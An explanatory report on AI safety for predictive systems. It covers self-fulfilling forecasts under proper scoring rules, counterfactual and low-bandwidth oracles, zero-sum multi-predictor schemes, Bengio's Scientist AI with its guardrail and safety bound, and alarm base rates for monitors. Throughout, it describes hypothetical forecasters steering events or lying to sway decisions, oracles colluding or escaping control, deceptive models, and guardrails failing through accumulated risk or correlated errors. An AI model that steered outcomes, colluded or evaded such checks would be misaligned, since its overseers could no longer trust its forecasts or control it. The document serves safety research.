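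### What a score-maximising forecaster publishes

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. If reporting a probability *p* makes the event happen with probability *f*(*p*), the expected loss is *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*². With *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, this equals 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

| Published forecast | Real chance afterwards | Expected loss |
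| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster optimized only for its score will publish 0% or 100%. Either forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points and moves the event's chance 30 points away from 50%.

The loss is still the squared error, (*p* − *f*(*p*))², plus the unpredictability of the event, *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), but the published prediction now affects both. Publishing 100% instead of 50% raises the squared error by 0.04 but lowers the unpredictability by 0.09.

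Weaker influence causes smaller distortions. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models the real chance as moving a fraction α of the way from a starting value towards the forecast. The example above has a starting value of 50% and α = 0.6. Extreme forecasts score best once α is above 0.5. With a starting value of 70% and α = 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 77%, which makes the real chance about 71%.

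Chan suggests auditing forecasters and fining them for misreporting. In Chan's model, a large enough expected fine brings the forecaster's best report close to the truth. But Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm, and that the auditor needs some idea of the true probability.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report, and no other, gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that for every such rule there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report is almost never a fixed point, because a small lie adds very little error. In Chan's model with a starting value of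 70% and α = 0.2, raising the forecast from 70% to 71% adds about 0.00006 of error and removes about 0.0008 of unpredictability.

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculate how far the best report can be from the real chance. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap is at most half the slope, which is how many points the real chance can move when the forecast moves by one point. A slope of 0.6 allows a gap of up to 30 points, and the gap in the example is 20. The report can be further from the fixed point than from the real chance, because the real chance has also moved away from the fixed point.

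They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear relationships between the forecast and the real probabilities. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the real probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. For scale, a forecast that wrongly moves 7 percentage points from one outcome to another is about 0.1 away from the real probabilities. The simulations don't show how large such errors would be in practice, because nobody knows how strongly people would react to a trusted AI forecaster.

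### When several forecasts would come true

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI forecasts a probability *p*, the real chance of a run is *f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Published chance of a run | Real chance afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
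| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. A forecast of 10% would have been exactly right, because publishing it would have led to a 10% chance of a run. The AI can prefer the forecast that ruins the bank without wanting the bank to fail. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that in the worst case this incentive could threaten human survival, because the behavior of living people is much harder to predict than the state of a world without them.

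For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the slope has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With a slope of 0.6 and a maximum distance of 0.01 from a fixed point, their rule makes accuracy near 2/3 matter nearly 1,200 times as much as accuracy near 1/2, so an AI trained on it might forecast badly near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no rule can give the guarantee, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

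Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the error, not the unpredictability. On this measure, a forecast of 50% in the first example has a loss of 0 and a forecast of 100% has a loss of 0.04, so lying no longer improves the score. The scorer doesn't know the real chance, but can estimate the error from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. This could work for a hospital that gives the same forecast to many similar patients, but not for a one-off event such as an election.

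This fix still leaves the bank in danger, because all three of its fixed points have an error of zero. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, illustrates the problem. A start-up is building a machine to predict everything, and its founder considers the machine an impartial observer. An intern objects that stocks will rise if the machine predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. The machine will therefore have several valid predictions, and choosing one means choosing a future for everybody. The founder suggests choosing at random, which horrifies the intern, who wants to teach the machine human values instead. But then the machine would be pursuing goals, which people hoped to avoid by building a predictor.

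*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes removing the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that people write down in advance. If a reader adopts any part of the set as the forecast and acts on it, the resulting probability must also be in the set. Every value in the set must arise this way, at least as a limit. The system reports the smallest set that meets both conditions.

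In simple cases, the answer is a range between the event's chance without a published forecast and the fixed point that repeated updating would reach. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if no forecast is published. Publishing 30% lowers the chance to about 25%, publishing 25% lowers it to about 20%, and so on down to 10%. The system would therefore report "10% to 30%", assuming that people react no more extremely to a range than to the numbers within it.

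Heitzig's rule gives the system no choice about what to predict, but people still have to decide which rule to use. A variant that includes every fixed point would give "10% to 90%" for the same bank. That range represents the possible futures more fairly but would be nearly useless to a depositor.

### A forecast for each possible response

Another option is to forecast what would happen under each response people might make. In the outbreak example, no single forecast is correct, but it is correct to forecast that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasting this way makes a correct forecast possible if the forecast affects the outcome only through the responses it covers.

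However, the forecaster may now give false forecasts to influence which response people choose. Suppose a company can launch one of two products, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities accurately, the company launches the first product and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports a 20% chance for the first product and an accurate 25% for the second, the company launches the second and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the first forecast was false, because the company never launches that product.

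The company could reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Boeken and colleagues show that if the company also adds a small enough bonus for accuracy, the forecaster's best policy is to give an honest forecast for the chosen action. But the company has to specify exactly what it wants, and the forecaster has a stake in the company's success. Hudson regards specifying people's preferences as one of the hard problems that using a predictor was supposed to avoid.

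Hudson's own solution uses two or more predictors. Each gets its ordinary score for the chosen action minus the average of the others' scores, so the final scores always sum to zero. For each action, the company believes the most favourable forecast. It takes the action that looks best on those forecasts.

Suppose both predictors understate the first product's chance as 20%. The company launches the second product, and both predictors do equally well, so each scores zero. But if one of them switches to an honest 50%, the company launches the first product. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.25 and the other has 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 at its rival's expense, which makes the shared lie unstable. Overstating the second product's chance doesn't work either, because the company would launch it and the honest predictor would again score higher. Steering the company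 toward a product that is easier to predict helps both predictors equally, so neither gains an advantage.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report) the company takes its preferred action and gets honest forecasts for that action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident.

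The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. The company also has to stick to its decision rule, which may be hard when two predictors disagree sharply and the rule requires it to ignore the more pessimistic one. The listed actions must be detailed enough, too. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch, the predictor can still influence what the professor orders. Hudson shows that a company can search a long and detailed list by repeatedly splitting it in half, so a thousand actions would take about ten comparisons.

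Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with high expected value, and the models learned from how their forecasts affected that choice. Models without the zero-sum score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising.

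In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Training it against a slightly different version of its own forecasts stopped the steering faster than removing the incentive to steer did. Both experiments used small networks that Hudson had rewarded for steering, so they show that the method can work but are weak evidence about large language models. The method also can't restrain predictors that share a goal other than their scores, since they could agree on a false forecast and accept a score of zero.

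### Hiding some answers at random

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent and would use its answers to escape human control if that increased its reward.

Their first design is the counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose an investor asks what a company's profit will be next year, and the hiding rate is 1%. The oracle writes down a number, and then a random device decides whether to hide it. In 99% of cases, the investor sees the number, but only after the oracle's episode has ended with a reward of zero. In the other 1%, the number goes to an automatic system, where nobody can read it. The system waits a year, looks up the profit, and rewards the oracle using a proper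 scoring rule.

The oracle has to answer before the draw. Influencing the investor can't increase its reward, which is zero whenever the investor reads the answer. To maximise its reward, it should forecast the profit expected if nobody reads the answer. In the bank example, it would report 30%, the chance of a run with no forecast, instead of predicting a certain run.

The most obvious drawback is speed, since the oracle gets only one scored answer per 100 questions on average. People also go without an answer 1% of the time, and they can't ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. A hidden answer also has to stay hidden, even if it warned of a disaster that people could have prevented.

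The automatic system needs an outcome to measure, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment in the hidden cases too. The system must also be immune to manipulation by the answers it scores.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When anyone read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when someone read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the ones people read. The self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5, which a counterfactual oracle is not trained to give.

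Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who has read it knows they aren't in the world where nobody read it. The objection is fair for an investor who wants to know the actual profit, but it matters less for warnings. A government deciding whether to impose social distancing wants to know how many people would fall ill if it did nothing, and a counterfactual oracle can predict this correctly if the government wouldn't act without a forecast.

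### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only pick from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of 20 companies. People read every answer and score the oracle on what happens afterwards. A name from a list is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release a dangerous AI.

The short list also allows questions that have no measurable answer. For example, people could ask which of several research projects is most promising, fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better they think its choice did.

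But the oracle can still make its answers come true. If investors buy whichever stock it names, any of the 20 names might prove correct, and its answer would determine which company does well. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same when the answer is published.

Answers that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose people think that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. If two oracles supply 5 bits each, and people can score the first half only after seeing the second, the oracles could cooperate to send a harmful 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring each part before asking for the next. For the same reason, each oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer.

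### Where hiding the answer is not enough

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't hide the answers of other predictors. If another company's model forecasts the same bank run and publishes the result, the first oracle has to predict how people will react to that forecast. The second model may itself be predicting what the first would have published. The first oracle's answer could then influence events even though nobody reads it. Asking about a world with no powerful AI systems would avoid this, but such a world is much less likely, so it is harder to get reliable predictions about it.

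Similar models can make self-fulfilling predictions without communicating. Suppose a hundred banks use copies of the same predictor. Each copy could infer that the others will probably give the same answer. If all of them forecast a crash, there will be one, so a copy might predict a crash just because it expects the others to. Hiding that copy's answer would not change this reasoning.

A user can also try to get the effect of a counterfactual oracle by prompting an ordinary predictor to suppose that a random device hid its answer. This is an observation conditional, so the predictor might infer that someone had tampered with the device. As with any unlikely observation, the less often the device hides answers, the more probable it is that a hidden malign AI faked the result. Hiding answers more often reduces that risk but leaves people with fewer answers.

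All of these designs change the oracle's incentives, but they don't guarantee that training produces a model that responds to those incentives. A deceptive model might give a harmful answer anyway, because people will read it 99% of the time and the automatic system will score it only 1% of the time.

### Whether a trained predictor would steer

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for influencing events. A language model learns from existing text, which its own forecasts did not affect. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski's story, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictor would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data, without recognising itself.

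But training on historical data doesn't teach a model to ignore the influence of its own forecasts either, because the data contain no cases in which its forecast should have changed something and didn't. A model that ignores its influence would fit the data as well as one that accounts for it. The data also include many human forecasters' discussions of how people will react to their forecasts, so a model could easily learn to do the same.

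Hudson describes several ways that steering could arise without anybody rewarding it directly. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers might also select for steering by accident. If a company publishes forecasts from a hundred models and keeps the models with the best records, it will favour any that made their own forecasts come true.

Repeated retraining can also cause harm without any steering. Suppose a company regularly retrains its model on the latest outcomes as if its forecasts hadn't affected them. In the first example, a forecast of 90% makes the real chance 74%, which becomes the next forecast. Later forecasts fall to about 64% and eventually 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, and they consider it potentially safer because the model doesn't choose among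 the fixed points to serve a goal. But the bank's fate would then depend on the first forecast. Starting at 50% would lead down to 10%, and starting at 70% would lead up to 90%.

Ideally, a predictor would never consider how its answer might affect whether that answer is true, a property researchers call consequence-blindness. This is hard to specify because an answer can have effects through its readers, other AI systems that anticipate it, similar models, and the questions people ask next. It is also unclear how to train for it, though *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes never letting the effects of published predictions feed back into training. Whenever people reacted to its answers, a consequence-blind predictor would be wrong in the same way as a counterfactual oracle.

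Developers can avoid most of these problems by choosing questions whose answers people can't affect. Publishing a forecast of a hurricane's path doesn't change the path, so *f* is flat and an ordinary proper scoring rule works as intended. But a good forecast of the number of deaths leads people to evacuate, which lowers the number. A developer who needs such forecasts could measure their influence by withholding a random few, where doing so is harmless, and comparing the outcomes with those that followed published forecasts.

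## Predictors trained to separate facts from claims

A language model learns from text, so asking it whether a drug works is close to asking what a document would say about the drug. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor that can answer whether the drug actually works. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world without acting in it, and one of its main uses would be checking the actions of AI agents. Bengio then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the training in more detail and proved a bound on the chance that it produces a dangerous predictor.

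### From a sentence to a hidden variable

Suppose author A's web page contains the sentence "This drug lowers blood pressure". Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting those words. The Scientist AI would instead train on the record "Author A wrote, on this site and date, that this drug lowers blood pressure", which is true even if the drug does not lower blood pressure.

The statement "This drug lowers blood pressure" also becomes a hidden variable, and the model has to estimate the probability that it is true. Training records contain a statement as fact only if it is a proved theorem, the output of a program, or a direct measurement. Everything else goes in as a claim that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data this way has to achieve, but they give no algorithm for it.

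The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after broad priors are updated on every record by Bayes' rule. Suppose the drug has a 20% chance of working before anyone writes about it. Author A has a 90% chance of claiming that it works if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A's claim raises the probability that the drug works to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. The same claim from a second, independent author with the same habits raises it to 69%. If the second author only copied A, it stays at 43%, which is why the records keep the source and date.

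In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. However often they repeat the claim, the model can find a better explanation for it than a flat Earth, such as that these people share a false belief. The interviewer objected that today's language models mostly reject conspiracy theories too. Bengio agreed, but said that those models still pick up errors and biases that most people share.

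### Two kinds of question

A user could ask this predictor what someone would say about the drug, or whether the drug works. In the SmartVault example, the predictor should give the human simulator's answer when asked what a person would say after watching the footage, and the direct translator's answer when asked whether the diamond is there.

The rewriting removes one reason why training would favour the simulator. When a thief tricks a labeller into writing "yes", the rewritten record reads "the labeller said that the diamond was there", which is correct. A model that represents the theft can explain this record, so it is not penalised for giving a low probability to the diamond being there. The fifty misleading labels would therefore no longer penalise the direct translator.

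Measurements need the same care as claims. If the developers write "the diamond is on the pedestal" whenever the camera shows it there, they put the camera's mistakes into the data as facts. Writing "the camera recorded an image of a diamond" avoids this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations might need their own form of statement, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat.

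### The Explainer

Outside mathematics, programming and science, nearly all the records would be claims, so the model would get little direct practice with factual statements on subjects such as psychology. Bengio said in the same interview that the system needs some verified facts for training. Their main use is to teach the model the form of a factual statement, which it then has to apply to subjects where it isn't given the answers.

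To give the predictor practice there, Bengio and colleagues add a component called the Explainer, which proposes a few hidden statements that might account for each record. For author A's claim, these might include "A's employer sells the drug" and "A misread a trial". The Explainer must also include the claim itself, "This drug lowers blood pressure". The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and to the record given the statements, and training adjusts the predictor to explain the record better. The predictor therefore has to assign a probability to the underlying fact whenever it explains why someone asserted it.

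The Explainer also helps answer questions. Suppose a user asks whether a trial of the drug will succeed. If the predictor gives the trial an 80% chance of success when the drug works and a 10% chance when it doesn't, and gives the drug a 69% chance of working, the answer is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 58%. Real questions would have too many hidden statements to cover them all, so the system samples several sets and averages the results. People can read the statements it used. Training penalises probabilities that contradict each other, so it should also penalise an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion.

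### Whether the hidden variable means the fact

The model gets no labels for whether the diamond is there in the cases that fool people, so the design depends on the hidden variable "the diamond is there" taking on its ordinary meaning without them.

Bengio and colleagues expect this because facts usually cause claims. A drug's real effect can explain what doctors write about it in several languages, why some patients stop taking it, and the patients' blood pressure readings. A model that used only claims would have to account for each of these separately. The researchers treat this as a premise to be tested by experiment. They suggest checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether questions about facts and questions about claims get suitably different answers.

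*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some support from an experiment with a small artificial world in which each subject has one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subject–attribute pairs. Some examples replace correct attributes with random ones, and whether the first pair is true is correlated with whether the second is. A model can therefore predict the second pair better if it detects whether the first is true. Language models trained on this data came to represent true and false statements in a way that a linear rule could separate.

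But the errors in that world are random, whereas people often make the same mistake for the same reason. The hidden variable could therefore come to represent "what a careful person would conclude from the evidence" instead of the truth. This would also explain claims across many authors and languages, since people generally write what they believe. Measurements can distinguish the two when everyone wrongly believes that a drug works, because the readings will show no effect. They help much less with a theft that left normal footage and no other trace that people could recognise.

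In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out that the hidden variables might change in meaning. He suggested checking them against what a normal language model would say. This would catch large changes, but a normal language model has mostly learned what people say, so the comparison is weakest where the facts and people's beliefs differ.

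### Honest silence

In the same talk, Bengio argued that the design doesn't require a solution to ELK because its failures would be one-sided. The model might give an uncertain answer despite having the relevant latent knowledge, but people could trust its confident answers. If it were uncertain whether an action was harmful, they would not take the action.

The formal version uses a margin to define failure. With a margin of 10%, the model fails if it gives a statement more than a 95% chance when the exact posterior is below 90%, or less than a 5% chance when the exact posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, if the model approaches the exact posterior on the questions people ask. The proof depends almost entirely on that assumption, because a model that is close to the posterior can't often be far from it.

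Harm is usually uncertain, so even an ideal model couldn't answer "yes" or "no" with confidence. Bengio would therefore ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies in a certain range, such as 90% to 95%. That question has a definite answer, even though nobody knows whether the harm will happen.

If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even the exact posterior will underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from the safety argument, along with deliberate misuse and errors caused by too little computation.

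### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues use a rule they call consequence-invariance to try to remove a forecaster's incentive to steer events. Under this rule, training must not favour one version of the model over another because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people act on its answers.

This rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one with the best record. A company that followed it strictly couldn't choose between models by how well its customers' decisions turned out, which is a fairly normal way to improve a product.

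The model still learns to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, because it has to answer questions like "What would happen if the system published this forecast?" The data stay fixed during each training run. If people later record what happened after a real forecast, they can add that record to the next model's training data as ordinary evidence.

In its mathematical form, the rule requires that swapping two futures make no difference to training if the prior treats them as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this kind of symmetry with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. Suppose the number starts at 0, and publishing any chance of "up" between 25% and 75% makes that the true chance. A predictor could pull the number to 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. A predictor with the symmetry can't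 do this, because the chance of "up" it gives at 5 must equal the chance of "down" it gives at −5. It can still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The exact posterior provably has this symmetry, but a partly trained model probably doesn't, so the requirement applies only to the training process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test by observing a model's behaviour.

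### The guardrail

Before users see an answer, software around the predictor uses the predictor to estimate how likely a particular harm is if the system gives the answer, and how likely if it gives no answer. Developers describe the harm in ordinary language. The software converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α. The same check could veto an AI agent's proposed actions.

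| Chance of harm if silent | Chance of harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision with α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 10% | 15% | 0.46 | Release |

The last answer adds by far the most risk, but it passes because log-odds respond mainly to proportional changes in the probability of harm when that probability is low. Developers would need a lower threshold where the background risk is high. The test also works only if silence is the cautious choice, which it wouldn't be for a system that warns people of floods.

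Risk can also build up over many answers. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to about 13% without any single answer coming near the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were the exact posterior. Developers would have to check this assumption for each harm and each way of using the system.

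If there are several fixed points, the software chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm.

### The safety bound

The theorem concerns predictors that defeat their own guardrails by rating harmful answers as safe. Under its definition, a predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, as calculated from the exact posterior, by more than a limit the developers set.

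Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, some share of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

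If at most one in a million predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. If training could multiply the share by a million, the bound would be a useless 100%.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands has the same upper bound. Showing that both factors are small is harder.

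| Step in the argument | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The exact posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved |
| The bound holds, given a limit on C_bad | Proved |
| R_shell is small for the harms that matter | Conjectured, with an informal argument |
| C_bad is small | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps total risk acceptable | Assumed |
| The predictor approaches the posterior with enough computing | Assumed |
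| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, but open to testing |

Nobody can compute either factor directly. Developers could search many random initialisations and training runs for dangerous predictors. Finding a lot of them in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

A weaker result doesn't depend on C_bad, so it holds even if C_bad is large. As compute increases, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the whole system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior. The result gives no guarantee about any model with only finite training.

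### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They use this figure only to convey scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

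But a neural network's errors often share a cause. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has a faulty concept of manipulation and classifies slow influence as harmless. That one fault could cause all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would then be at least 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that dangerous predictors could be much more common than they expect if training barely penalises the relevant errors.

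R_shell also depends on the band. For the bands that a well-trained model would reach, it is a share of the extremely rare random networks that happen to predict very well. Whether those are mostly honest is much the same question as whether an honest predictor is simpler than a deceptive model. Bengio asked 80,000 Hours what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. A typical one could do very little, since it can't do anything useful either, but that is little evidence about whether the rare ones that predict well are honest.

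Bengio also used the game of Go to show how rare successful agents are. If 1 move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But developers have trained networks that win at Go, because rewarding wins makes an extremely rare kind of player common. So rarity before training isn't enough, and C_bad has to be small as well. The argument for a small C_bad is that the Scientist AI's training contains no reward for causing harm. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from reinforcement learning, but accurate predictors could still share an ordinary feature that also makes them dangerous.

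### Whether the guarantee needs ELK

Bengio and colleagues say they only partly mitigate the ELK problem. People can ask the predictor about anything they can put into words, but the network may also represent things that no statement expresses. They argue that the safety guarantee doesn't require access to those hidden beliefs. If some process inside the network steered its answers towards a harmful goal, either its planning would appear in the Explainer's statements, or the network would have to give a coordinated series of wrong harm estimates. Under the theorem, a network that gives such estimates already counts as dangerous, whatever it represents internally.

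The counting is right because the definition of "dangerous" depends only on what deployment would cause. But this moves the ELK problem into the two factors. The argument that those factors are small works best for a network with a secret plan, because few patterns of error would serve any particular plan and nothing in training favors those patterns.

A predictor can act as a human simulator without planning to. If "the diamond is safe" came to mean "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is safe", the predictor would underestimate the harm of every plan that fools people. These errors would be perfectly coordinated because they would all come from the same shift in meaning. Training might encourage this shift even without feedback from the consequences of predictions. To explain millions of claims, the network must model what people conclude well, and it could reuse that model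 to answer factual questions.

Refusing to act when the predictor is unsure wouldn't help, because the simulator's predictions would be confident. People who see a diamond on its pedestal are confident that nobody has taken it, so the predictor might assign theft a 1% probability when the exact posterior, which takes the vault's actions into account, is 60%. Bengio describes a failure in which the predictor gives no answer, but here it would give a confident wrong answer.

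Bengio and colleagues reply that a gap between 1% and 60% is a prediction error, which training penalises. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior can minimise and that gives real weight to questions about harm. The human simulator would not minimise such an objective. But nobody can compute the exact posterior for a realistic set of statements, so a practical objective has to rely on signs of error, such as explanations that contradict one another or fit the records badly. A consistent human simulator would show few of these signs on thefts that left no recognisable trace. The guarantee therefore does not need a general method for reading hidden beliefs, but it still needs training to favour direct translation on questions about harm, which is the part of ELK that matters most here.

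### Experiments and objections

The one experiment on LawZero's research page studies existing language models and doesn't test the Scientist AI's honesty. The researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often tell with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so the researchers discuss whether models could detect from such disturbances that they are in training.

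LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to help train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as a work in progress.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model on the rewritten data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee. Most of the open models that LawZero tried also scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, which makes it harder to show that training for honesty doesn't reduce capability. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had overfitted them to the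 benchmarks.

Most independent criticism has addressed the general idea. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal, argues that a system asked how to cure cancer might output steps that include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail should catch this, but only if its harm estimate is right. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what from passively reading data. One commenter replied that people's own causal language is usually reliable, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the data could include records of what other agents did and what followed. Such records help with causes that someone has already investigated. To find new ones, someone would have to run experiments, which the Scientist AI could suggest.

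According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, critics also object that the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory and that it may arrive too late to matter.

Bengio also plans to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm. This brings back the SmartVault's problem, because a search over actions tends to find those whose harm the predictor underestimates. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network and stopping the agent from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. That would help with errors the network can recognise as doubtful, but not with a confident human simulator.

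A fine-tuned guardrail is the version people could use soonest, and companies could add it to the monitors they already run on their agents. The theorem wouldn't cover it, so they would have to test it like any other monitor, by measuring how many harmful actions it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

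## Alarms on a model's internals, written reasoning and sensors

An alarm only has to go off more often when something is wrong than when nothing is; it doesn't have to report what the model represents. When it goes off, people can pause the system, withhold an output or investigate, without having to believe anything the model tells them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

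### Base rates

Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of bad cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. A million cases then divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (about 1%) are correct, so treating an alarm as proof of wrongdoing would nearly always be a mistake.

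The probe can still be very useful. By reviewing the roughly 1% of cases it flags, people would find 95 of the 100 bad ones, whereas the same number of random reviews would find about one. If reviewing an alarm costs *c* and stopping a bad case saves *h*, the reviews are worthwhile when 95*h* is more than 10,094*c*, or when *h* is more than about 106 times *c*. This condition is easy to meet if a review takes a minute and the harm is a stolen diamond, but much harder to meet if each alarm shuts down a hospital's computers.

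A second detector could filter the alarms before a person sees them. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 90 bad cases and 100 harmless ones set off both, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. If both detectors react to the same unusual but harmless cases, the second helps much less.

When there is no alarm, the chance that a case is bad falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. But this depends on the 95% figure, which developers can measure only on bad cases they have recognised. If half of all bad cases are of a kind that the probe always misses, the chance falls only to about 1 in 19,000, and nobody would notice that it was higher than calculated.

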